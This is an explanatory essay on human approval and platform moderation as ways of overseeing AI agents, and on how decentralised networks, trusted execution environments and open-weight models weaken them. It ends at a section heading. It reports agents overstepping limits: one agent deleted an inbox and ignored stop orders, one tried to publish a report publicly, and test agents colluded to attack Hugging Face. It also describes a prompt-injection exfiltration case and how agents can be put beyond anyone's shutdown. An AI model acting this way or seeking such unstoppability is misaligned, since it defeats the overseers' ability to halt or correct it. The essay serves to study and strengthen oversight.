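# Human Approval and Platform Moderation as Oversight of AI Agents, and Why Both Weaken on Decentralised Networks

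## What human approval, platform moderation and decentralised networks are

Human approval and platform moderation are two ways to oversee AI agents, which are AI models connected to software that lets them take actions such as sending messages, running code or paying for things. Under human approval, which researchers also call human-in-the-loop control, certain actions take effect only after a person agrees to them. Under platform moderation, a service operator enforces its own rules by removing content or by limiting, suspending or closing the account behind it.

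Human approval requires a person to see a proposed payment before it goes out, and platform moderation requires a company to control the account that the agent uses. Decentralised networks remove some of these opportunities to intervene, because many independent operators run them under a shared protocol (a common set of technical rules) and no operator controls the network alone. Bitcoin is the best-known example. Hu and Rong (2026) argue in *Sovereign Agents* that agents on such networks undermine both kinds of oversight, because there may be no single party who could stop them. How far this is true depends on which components an agent uses and who runs them.

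### What counts as an agent

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, uses working criteria instead of choosing one. To count as an agent, a system had to make consequential decisions without constant user input, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, change things in the world through tools, and handle loosely worded instructions. A chatbot that only answers questions does not qualify, because it does not change anything in the world through tools.

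Nearly all the products in the survey depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Twenty of the 30 document a way for the user to pause or stop the agent. For four others, the researchers found no documented stop option even though the agents run by themselves. The survey relied on public information and involved no testing, so products without a documented stop option may still have one.

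### One agent on an ordinary cloud service

Suppose a hobby investor sets up an agent to grow a small sum of money and has not looked at it since the weekend. In the morning the agent collects overnight prices and news and sends them to a language model, which returns a proposed trade. The agent then buys 200 dollars' worth of a digital token. Around noon it posts about the trade on its social media account and answers a few followers. In the evening it checks its balance and uses some of its profits to pay for another day of computing power.

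If this trading agent runs on an ordinary cloud service, with its money at a payment firm, five parties can step in.

| Party | What it can do | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Switch the agent off, change its instructions, or insist on approving each trade | Posts already published and trades already made |
| The model provider | Cut off access to the model | The server, the accounts and the money |
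| The cloud host | Shut down the rented server | The accounts and the money, which a copy on another server could use |
| The social platform | Delete posts or suspend the account | The trading |
| The payment firm | Freeze the money or refuse payments | The posting, until the server rental runs out |

The user and the cloud host can halt the whole agent, while the social platform can stop only one of its activities. The model provider's power falls in between, because nine of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined let the user choose among providers, so a refusal by one company may only lead the user to switch to another.

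Being able to see what an agent is doing is also separate from being able to stop it. The same survey describes HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot cannot foresee every setting in which a customer will use an agent, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Either may be able to stop an agent but lack the information to know when to do so.

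Override power is the practical ability to change, halt or end a running system. Hu and Rong ask, "who can decisively intervene when something must stop, change, or be ended?" In the cloud version of the trading agent, a regulator can order one of the companies to stop the agent. Override power is different from the right to intervene. A thief with the user's password has override power without that right, and a court may have every right to order a shutdown but find nobody able to carry it out.

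### The parts of a decentralised network

The trading agent could do the same day's work with fewer of these companies if it ran on decentralised infrastructure. People put agents there mainly to earn money, according to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026). Each part of that infrastructure either does a job that one of the five parties did before or protects the agent from one of them.

A blockchain is a ledger, or running record of transactions, copied across many computers. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains how these computers protect the ledger from tampering. Users submit transactions, and one of the computers bundles them into a block. Every block contains a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the block before it. If someone alters an old entry, the hash of its block changes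 and no longer matches the one stored in the next block, so the other computers can detect and reject the alteration. Anyone may take part in a permissionless blockchain without authorisation, whereas an owner or a consortium admits the participants in a permissioned one and can remove them. A permissionless blockchain would replace the trading agent's payment firm, recording the agent's money and carrying its payments without a company that could open or close the account.

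The computers need a way to tell genuine payment orders from forged ones. Each user's account therefore has a private key, a secret number that its holder uses to sign orders. Anyone can check the signature against a matching public key, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. *Ethereum accounts*, a page in the documentation of Ethereum, a large permissionless blockchain, notes that opening such an account costs nothing and that anyone with the private key controls it. Nobody can reset a lost key, so, as Yaga and colleagues point out, losing the key means losing the money. They also note that a user whose key is stolen generally cannot reverse the thief's transfers. If only the trading agent had the key to its account, it could pay and trade freely, and its user could not take the money back.

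Programs can hold money on a blockchain too. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain and run by the network's computers, which must all reach the same result. *Introduction to smart contracts*, also from Ethereum's documentation, compares it to a vending machine, which releases a snack when someone inserts the right coins and presses the right button, without a shop assistant's approval. A contract has no private key, and by default nobody can delete it, but its author can write powers into it before putting it on the network. The page's sample code lets only the vending machine's owner refill it, and the page also describes contracts that release money only when enough keyholders sign, such as four of seven. The trading agent could keep its savings in a contract that pays out a fixed sum each day, or in one that pays only when the user also signs. Whether the user keeps a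 veto depends on the code the contract had when it was put on the network.

Smart contracts cannot fetch information from outside the blockchain by themselves, and a single contract on Ethereum can be no larger than 24 kilobytes, far smaller than a language model. The model that picks the trades therefore has to run on an ordinary computer off the blockchain.

Validators are the operators who check transactions and put them in order. *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, another page of the Ethereum documentation, sets out the procedure:

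1. An operator deposits 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, and joins the pool of validators.
2. Every 12 seconds the protocol picks one validator at random to propose the next block.
3. Other validators rerun the transactions in the block and vote on whether it is valid.
4. The block becomes final once validators with at least two-thirds of all the deposited money agree on the history that includes it.

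A validator who proposes two blocks at once, or casts contradictory votes, forfeits some or all of the deposit, a penalty known as slashing. Validators would check that each of the trading agent's payments is properly signed and covered by the balance, then enter it in the ledger. A single validator who left a payment out would only delay it, since another validator proposes a block 12 seconds later.

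Whoever owns the computer that the trading agent runs on can normally read and change anything on it, including a private key. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that is meant to prevent this. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry group, describes TEEs as isolated and secure against unauthorised access or changes to programs and data in use. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all make processors with this feature. Inside a TEE, the agent could generate its own key and keep it from the machine's owner and even from the user who launched the agent. The owner could still switch the machine off. TEEs don't require a decentralised network, and Microsoft offers them in its Azure cloud.

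Outsiders cannot look inside a TEE, so they need remote attestation to provide evidence of what is running there. *RFC 9334*, a technical specification for the internet, describes a scheme in which one machine produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a third party uses the result to decide whether to trust the machine. According to *The Agent Economy* (2026), an agent could use attestation to show that its code matches an expected fingerprint, that the protected environment is genuine, and that secrets such as private keys have not leaked. The claim about secrets is only as reliable as the processor's defences. A follower considering giving the trading agent money to invest could use attestation to check whether the agent runs the code its user published, but not whether that code trades well or honestly.

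A decentralised compute network is a marketplace in which independent owners rent out processors under a shared protocol. It is usually called a DePIN, short for decentralised physical infrastructure network. Smart contracts match jobs with machines and pay the owners in digital tokens. Hu and Rong give io.net and Render as examples, and *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI projects that use blockchains, adds Akash and several more. According to *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), any person or smart contract can buy computation on such networks without an account or a company's consent. The trading agent would rent its computing power on one of these networks and pay from its own blockchain account. If one owner stopped serving it, it could look for another.

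None of these parts replaces the social platform. As long as the trading agent posts on a company's service, that company can suspend the agent's account, regardless of how its money and machines are managed. The model provider may also keep its power over the agent, depending on which model the agent uses.

### Autonomy, decentralisation and open weights

Accounts of such agents easily run together three properties that have different effects on who can stop them.

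Autonomy means acting without continuous direction. Staufer and colleagues rate it on a five-level scale, from agents whose users make the decisions to agents whose users only watch. Perplexity's browser agent Comet is at the top of the scale because, after sending a request, the user has little chance to intervene until the agent has finished. Although Comet is highly autonomous, it has an obvious operator because it is one company's product.

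A decentralised system has no single operator, and it need not be intelligent. A smart contract that pays out the same sum every month follows a rigid rule, yet it may be far harder to stop than Comet. Decentralisation is also a matter of degree. Lui and colleagues assess AI projects by who controls the data, computing power, model ownership, rewards and governance, and they count a project as decentralised if it meets some or all of these criteria. Knowing that a system is called decentralised is therefore not enough to work out who can stop it. A permissioned blockchain, for example, may run on many computers in many places while the consortium behind it can still replace blocks.

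Software developers, the operators who publish blocks and ordinary users each have some influence over a blockchain, even a permissionless one, so Yaga and colleagues reject the popular claim that no one controls it. In 2016, after an attacker drained about 50 million dollars from a smart contract on Ethereum, a clear majority of users agreed to move to a new version of the blockchain that returned the money. On a decentralised network, no single party can make such a change.

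A model has open weights when its developer publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's answers. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, and the developer cannot recall the copies. An open-weight model can be used without an autonomous agent or a decentralised network, as when a student runs one on a laptop to answer homework questions. An agent can also use a decentralised network without using an open-weight model. The trading agent could rent all its processors from a decentralised compute network and still send each decision to a closed model, whose provider could quickly cut it off.

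Seven of the 30 agent products in the index, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, have an open-source framework around the model. Anyone may read and copy the framework's code, but this does not give them the model.

Now suppose the trading agent has all three properties. It acts without direction, runs its own copy of an open-weight model on processors that many different people own, and keeps its private key in a TEE. The user can no longer switch it off unless someone built in that power beforehand, and the agent doesn't depend on any model provider, cloud host or payment firm. Hu and Rong use the term "infrastructural hardness" for how far the underlying systems resist intervention by any single party. On their account, the same agent would score low if it ran on an ordinary cloud, however sophisticated its AI. People in the blockchain world call agents at the hard end "sovereign",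 though authors define the word differently. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* dates a working example to 2024.

Several parties can still act against this version of the trading agent. The owner of a machine can unplug it, the social platform can close the account, and validators and users can agree to change the ledger. No single party can override the agent, so the oversight that remains is partial, and some of it requires many strangers to act at once.

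## How human approval works and what it depends on

While the trading agent runs on an ordinary cloud service, its user can insist on approving each trade. Suppose the model picks a token and the agent draws up an order for 200 dollars' worth of it. The software around the model holds the order and sends the user a message with the token, the amount and buttons to approve or reject it. The user decides whether the order makes sense. The software releases the order if the user approves it and cancels it if the user rejects it, in which case the agent has to propose something else or do nothing.

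Commercial products work in much the same way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two. OpenAI's Operator requires the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences and to keep watching while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and it declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents either prompts for a yes or no, or returns the proposed action so that a person can change its details. In both products, the agent must pause before a consequential action, show a person what it proposes, and resume only after an explicit decision, which the software records.

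### Approval, monitoring and review

Two other arrangements keep a person involved. Under monitoring, the agent acts without waiting while a person watches and can interrupt. Under review, a person inspects what the agent did afterwards. An investor who reads each day's trades in the evening can correct the agent's instructions for the next day, but the money has already been spent. Review works better where somebody can still undo the action, as with a draft document.

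Developers often combine these arrangements. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agent software, describes agents that run on their own but stop and ask when they meet a warning sign, such as sensitive data or an irreversible step. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing the user the whole plan first, asking again before irreversible or ambiguous steps, and keeping a way to pause the agent or take over from it.

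The errors a person can catch depend on when the agent requests approval. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later step, and a request that comes only after an irreversible action is "notification rather than control".

### The five conditions

An approval stops a harmful action only if five conditions hold:

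1. The action has to pass a gate, meaning software that holds it until a person decides.
2. The person has to see what the action would do (visibility).
3. The person has to know enough to tell a harmful action from a harmless one (competence).
4. The person needs enough time to look and think.
5. A refusal has to bind, so that the action does not happen anyway.

A gate has to cover every route to the same result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an incident at the company in which its model, Claude, failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt, but a gate that covered only the internal drive would have missed it.

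Engineers can test an approval gate without testing the judgement of the person who approves requests. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) did this for robots. With the gate in place, the software blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, and without it, all of them went ahead. The experimenters generated the approvals at random, so the result measures how well the software enforced approval, not how well people would decide what to approve.

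Making harm visible to the person approving an action is hard, because the harm may lie in earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A supplier's note with hidden instructions leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file. Even a request that concerns a single step can be opaque. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) mentions a prompt to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine, although approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

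Even competent reviewers may reasonably disagree about what is too risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers and label 125 actions of a coding agent. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might disagree more or less than these simulated ones, but for many borderline actions, whether a reviewer calls the action safe depends on how much risk that reviewer will accept.

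The time each decision takes limits how many actions one person can approve. If an agent takes 1,200 actions a day and each decision takes 30 seconds, the reviewer needs 10 hours a day without a break, and three such agents would require 30 hours of review a day. Thirty seconds is realistic, since the median decision in an experiment by Hossain and colleagues took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on how much information the screen showed.

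### A simple model

A formula shows how the conditions combine:

share of harmful actions stopped = share gated × chance of recognition × chance that the refusal takes effect

Visibility, competence and time all affect the recognition term in the formula, which is the chance that a reviewer who receives a harmful request sees the problem and refuses. Suppose that 90% of an agent's harmful actions reach a gate, the reviewer recognises 60% of those, and every refusal binds. Approval then stops 0.9 × 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.54 of the harmful actions, or 54 out of 100. Of the remaining 46, 10 never reach the reviewer and the reviewer approves 36.

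Because the formula multiplies its terms, the result is zero if any term is zero. If no harmful action reaches an approval gate, approval stops none of them, however alert and expert the reviewer is. This would be true of the trading agent's payments if the agent alone held the private key to its account, unless a smart contract holding the money required approval.

The formula counts a 5-dollar mistake the same as a 5,000-dollar one. It also treats its terms as independent, although sending more actions to the reviewer raises the share gated and may lower the chance of recognition by tiring the reviewer.

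### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, so a hobby investor's trading agent would probably not be covered. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, override it, interrupt it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

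The article does not require human approval of every action. It comes closest to doing so in its rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Of the five conditions, Article 14 covers competence and the power to intervene, but it does not say how much time a reviewer should have for each decision. Regulators may also struggle to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there are no clear standards for judging when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer has recognised automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the law for focusing on the providers of AI systems and paying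 too little attention to design and working context as causes of the bias.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the AI Omnibus, a law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties and gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

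### Automation bias in experiments

According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias leads people to follow incorrect advice and to miss problems that the system did not flag. Someone reviewing an agent's actions can easily make both errors, because each proposal amounts to advice to go ahead and usually comes without a warning.

Much of the experimental evidence comes from studies of doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model. The model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When its advice came with a citation that seemed to support it, physicians' adoption of correct recommendations rose from 34% to 77%, but their resistance to incorrect ones fell from 92% to 35%. An agent that cites a source for each proposal could therefore make reviewers more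 likely to approve bad proposals as well as good ones.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found a smaller effect. They judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), wrong advice led them to give up a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make this more frequent but seemed to make the errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it is not comparable with the rate at which physicians resisted wrong advice.

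These doctors were answering questions, whereas an approver has to say yes or no to an action. Hossain and colleagues tested that task by assigning each of 80 volunteers to one of four versions of an approval screen and giving each person 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
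| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around what the action would bring about | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The further gain from organising them could be chance, since the margin of error includes no effect. Volunteers with the best screen still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, even though every harmful request in the experiment reached a person and the two fullest screens contained the facts needed to judge it. Trained reviewers might do better than unpaid volunteers from social media. But half the requests in the experiment were harmful, and real reviewers, who see a far smaller share, may be less alert.

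A better display can also make people overconfident. Hossain and colleagues cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which an interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster also raised their false confidence.

### What users of coding agents approve

Coding agents provide the most data on approval in daily use, because many of them ask before running a command. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these permission prompts. Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so the high rate alone does not prove carelessness.

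Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the chance of recognition in the formula were 13.6% and the other terms stayed the same, approval would stop 12% of harmful actions.

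The company has a commercial interest in these figures, which it published to explain why an automated check would replace most permission prompts in Claude Code. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual. Even so, the drop over the course of a session fits developers' own accounts. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they often approve requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something".

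Many users switch approval off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. The Decoder reports that an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and gave it more freedom as they gained experience. According to Digital Watch, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, although The Decoder describes the increase as modest. These users have moved from approving actions to monitoring them. That may suit them for work they can undo, but they will sometimes notice a harmful action only after it has happened.

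*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Accident reports cannot show how often approval prevents damage, because people do not report accidents that were avoided.

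### Code review under a growing load

Software companies have long used a slower form of approval. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it becomes part of the shared code. Coding agents now write many of these changes, so researchers can follow over months how reviewers respond to them.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals, and the study did not measure code quality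 directly. Yu and colleagues think habit is the likelier explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. Output per developer had roughly doubled by April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

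The firm coped mainly by handing reviews to software. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about half. In terms of the formula, the share gated by a person fell, and the chance of recognition probably did too.

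This did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and follow-up repairs did not become unusually common. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss some defects and long-term costs, and that the firm's enthusiasm for AI makes it unusual. Toward the end of the period, the firm also chose to let software approve some changes automatically, so tired reviewers do not explain the whole decline in human review.

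In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who were interviewed or surveyed describe similar pressures, including fatigue, and say they skim or skip some reviews. The paper also mentions StrongDM, a company whose instructions to its agents forbid any human review of code.

### When a refusal does not bind

In the OpenClaw case of February 2026, approval failed even though the user understood what was going wrong. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, had told hers to "confirm before acting", according to Krebs on Security (2026). It began deleting the messages in her inbox en masse without asking, and kept going after she repeatedly ordered it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the computer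 hosting it.

Yue could see the deletions and was sure they were wrong. She had no gate, because she had only instructed the model to ask for confirmation, and apparently no separate software blocked the deletions until she approved them. Her orders to stop were also only messages, which the agent could fail to follow. Her remaining control was physical access to the machine, which she would not have had if the agent had been running on a stranger's computer.

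An organisation can check in advance whether its orders to stop will work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this a stand-down drill. The organisation tells an agent to stop, then verifies that the agent can no longer access any systems and has stopped all activity. An agent should get no access to the organisation's systems until it passes.

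The article also recommends testing agents as a team, and cites an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately during security tests instead communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed what they could do together. Even a successful team drill covers only the circumstances the organisation thought to test.

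### Asking less often

Defenders of human approval accept that people get tired and argue that the software should ask for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common design in which fixed rules block dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones, and send only the rest to a person. The rules sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. If only 20 of the 1,200 daily actions were large or irreversible, a reviewer could spend 30 seconds on each and finish in 10 minutes.

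Approval can stop more harm when the reviewer gets fewer requests, if the reviewer's judgement improves enough. In the earlier example, suppose that sorting lowers the share of harmful actions gated from 0.9 to 0.8, because the rules let a few more through, but a less tired reviewer recognises 75% of the gated ones instead of 60%. Approval then stops 0.8 × 0.75 × 1.0 = 0.60 of the harmful actions, up from 0.54. If recognition rose only to 67%, approval would stop slightly less harm than before.

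Turan explored this trade-off in a simulation. In one version, the reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then became less reliable with each further request. When the software sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best result in that version came from sending 64% of actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through. These results depend on the assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in real people. The examples were chosen to be difficult, and the best setting still sent most actions to the reviewer, so the simulation supports asking for approval less often, but not rarely.

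In practice, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may think harder about a whole plan than about one command in a long series, although they may also reject plans for reasons of taste rather than safety. In the experiment with the paid testers, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

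Sorting can also miss harm that builds up over several actions that each look routine. Twenty purchases of 50 dollars could all fall under a limit that would catch one purchase of 1,000 dollars, and the invoice file passed every check that looked only at the final step. Software that tracks where each file came from can catch many such cases. A monitor built by Hossain and colleagues detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. But when the sorting software wrongly treats an action as routine, the action goes ahead and no one has a chance to refuse it.

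## How platform moderation works and what it depends on

Platform moderation usually starts after an agent has acted, so it can catch conduct that no person had to approve. Suppose the trading agent buys a digital token and then falsely tells its followers on social media that a large exchange is about to list the token. The followers buy, the price rises, and the agent sells at a profit. Its user never saw the post. The social platform has a rule against financial deception, but somebody there has to notice the post and decide how to respond.

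### From the rule to the appeal

Platforms first set a rule, so that moderators have a standard to apply, and then look for posts that may break it. A follower who lost money because of a post may report it, or a classifier, a program trained to recognise content that breaks the rules, may flag it. Doubtful cases go to a human reviewer, who reads the post and perhaps looks through the account's history.

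The platform then has to attribute the post to someone. It can normally link the post to an account easily, since anyone who posts must log in, but linking it to a person depends on what the platform asked for at registration, which may have been only an email address. The platform can then delete the post, attach a warning to it, show the account to fewer people, or suspend or close the account. The account holder may appeal, and a second reviewer upholds or reverses the decision.

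Platform moderation can stop a harmful agent only if four conditions hold. The platform must be able to see the agent's conduct. It must be able to link that conduct to an account, and preferably to the person behind it. It must control something the agent cannot easily replace, such as an account with many followers. It also needs a reason to act, because moderation costs money and sometimes drives customers away.

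The false tip shows how the first condition can be only partly met. The social platform sees the post but not the sale that followed, and the service that carried out the sale doesn't see the post. Either company might think that what it sees is ordinary business.

### When the account belongs to an agent

Platforms designed these steps for human users, who write a limited number of posts and mostly care about keeping their accounts, but an agent can post all day. According to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, reported about 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments in its first two months, which works out to roughly 270,000 messages a day.

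Suppose that 1% of those messages broke the rules, and that a classifier caught 90% of the harmful ones but also flagged 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it would flag 2,430 harmful messages and about 2,670 harmless ones. A person who spent 30 seconds on each flagged message would need more than 42 hours to review one day's flags, and the classifier would still miss 270 harmful messages. The platform could act on the flags without human review, but it would wrongly penalise thousands of harmless messages a day.

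New accounts are also easy to create. Suspension hurts a person who has spent years building an audience, but it matters much less to someone who runs dozens of agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents registered on the site, an average of 88 each. Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register more.

Finally, the platform may not know who runs the agent, and that person may be unaware of what it has done. If the trading agent's user has not checked on it since the weekend, a warning sent on Monday will change nothing unless the agent itself reads the message and adjusts.

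### What each platform can take away

The companies that can act against an agent differ in what they see and what they control. The table shows what each type of company usually sees and controls.

| Platform | What it controls | What it usually sees | How easily the agent's owner could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Access to the model | Requests to the model and its answers | Easily, if the agent works with several models |
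| Cloud host | The rented machine | Traffic and computing load, rarely the content | Fairly easily, if the owner has kept a copy of the agent |
| Social network | The account and its posts | Posts, messages and logins | A new account is easy to open, but its followers are gone |
| Code repository | The account, its projects and any web pages hosted there | Proposed code and comments | A new account is easy to open, but it has no track record |
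| Payment firm | The account and the money in it | Amounts, recipients and often the owner's identity | Another firm may accept the owner, but frozen money stays frozen |

The payment firm best meets two of the four conditions, because it often knows its customer's name and holds something of value, but it sees very little of what the agent does apart from paying. The model provider can perhaps see best what an agent is trying to do, but it may know the customer only as a business that resells access to the model. New duties on hosts and payment firms could change what they must know about their customers.

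### Why a platform would act

In the United States, platforms moderate mostly for commercial reasons. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what others post on it. It also protects a platform that in good faith removes material it finds objectionable. Outside exceptions such as federal criminal law and intellectual property, an American platform is largely free to delete the trading agent's false tip or leave it up. It may choose to delete the tip because advertisers and users dislike fraud.

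The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, adds a legal reason. A company that hosts other people's content is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it can lose this protection if it learns of the material and fails to remove it promptly. It must also give people a way to report illegal content. The act does not require platforms to search everything they carry, so the platform may have no legal reason to look at the post until the follower complains. A clear report of fraud gives it one. If the post is unpleasant but lawful, the platform applies its own rules.

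Both laws were written with content from users in mind, and a post by a user's agent probably counts as the user's. It is less clear how the laws apply when the platform's own AI wrote the post. Both laws also assume that a company or person provides the service and can remove content.

### Moltbook

Moltbook was built like Reddit, with topic communities, comments and votes, and presented itself as a site where only agents posted. Most of these agents ran on OpenClaw, the software that had deleted Summer Yue's email. Moltbook's founders could delete posts or close the whole site, as forum owners usually can. Moderators within each community could curate content and enforce local rules, according to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026).

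They had power only over the site itself. The agent software ran on the owners' computers or rented servers and only exchanged text with Moltbook, which controlled neither those machines nor the agents' access to language models. An agent expelled from the forum would have lost its audience there but could have continued its other activities.

Attribution was a worse problem. On 31 January, Wiz's researchers found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone. A stranger could post as any agent or rewrite any existing post, so the name on a post didn't prove who had written it. Matt Schlicht, one of the founders, had said publicly that AI wrote all the site's code. The Moltbook team fixed the vulnerabilities within hours with Wiz's help.

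The site then went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's login credentials, so no agent could post again until it had new ones (Li, 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*). This was a very effective way to stop agents on one site, and it took one decision by one company. It was also crude, because it shut out harmless agents too.

#### How much of it agents wrote

Moltbook became famous in its first days for posts in which agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and declared hostility to humanity. It was unclear how many of these posts came from agents. Wiz found that the platform had no way to check whether a poster was an AI or a person running a script.

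Li tried to tell them apart by timing. OpenClaw agents wake up on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals, while one that a person keeps prompting should post irregularly. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

If an agent posts every four hours on average and the gaps have a standard deviation of one hour, the coefficient of variation is 0.25. If the standard deviation is eight hours, it is 2. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as influenced by humans. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced, with the rest in between. None of the six viral themes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

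These percentages are rough and leave out more than four-fifths of the 55,932 agents in the data, because those agents had posted too little to classify. Li's main check on the method was the shutdown, but the paper gives two contradictory accounts of who returned first afterwards. In one, human-run accounts came back first because somebody had to enter new credentials by hand, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. In the other, the share of autonomous accounts rose to 47.9% in the days after the restart because agents on a schedule supposedly needed no manual help and returned before their owners did.

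Even a perfect test of timing would not show who chose the content. A person can instruct an agent to advertise a token every four hours and then leave it alone. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes Moltbook's agents as closer to programmable characters than to independent actors, because their owners write the files that set their personality and topics. A language model may have written most of the text while people chose most of the topics. This makes the owner the natural person for a moderator to hold responsible, if the platform can identify them.

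#### Spam and what followed

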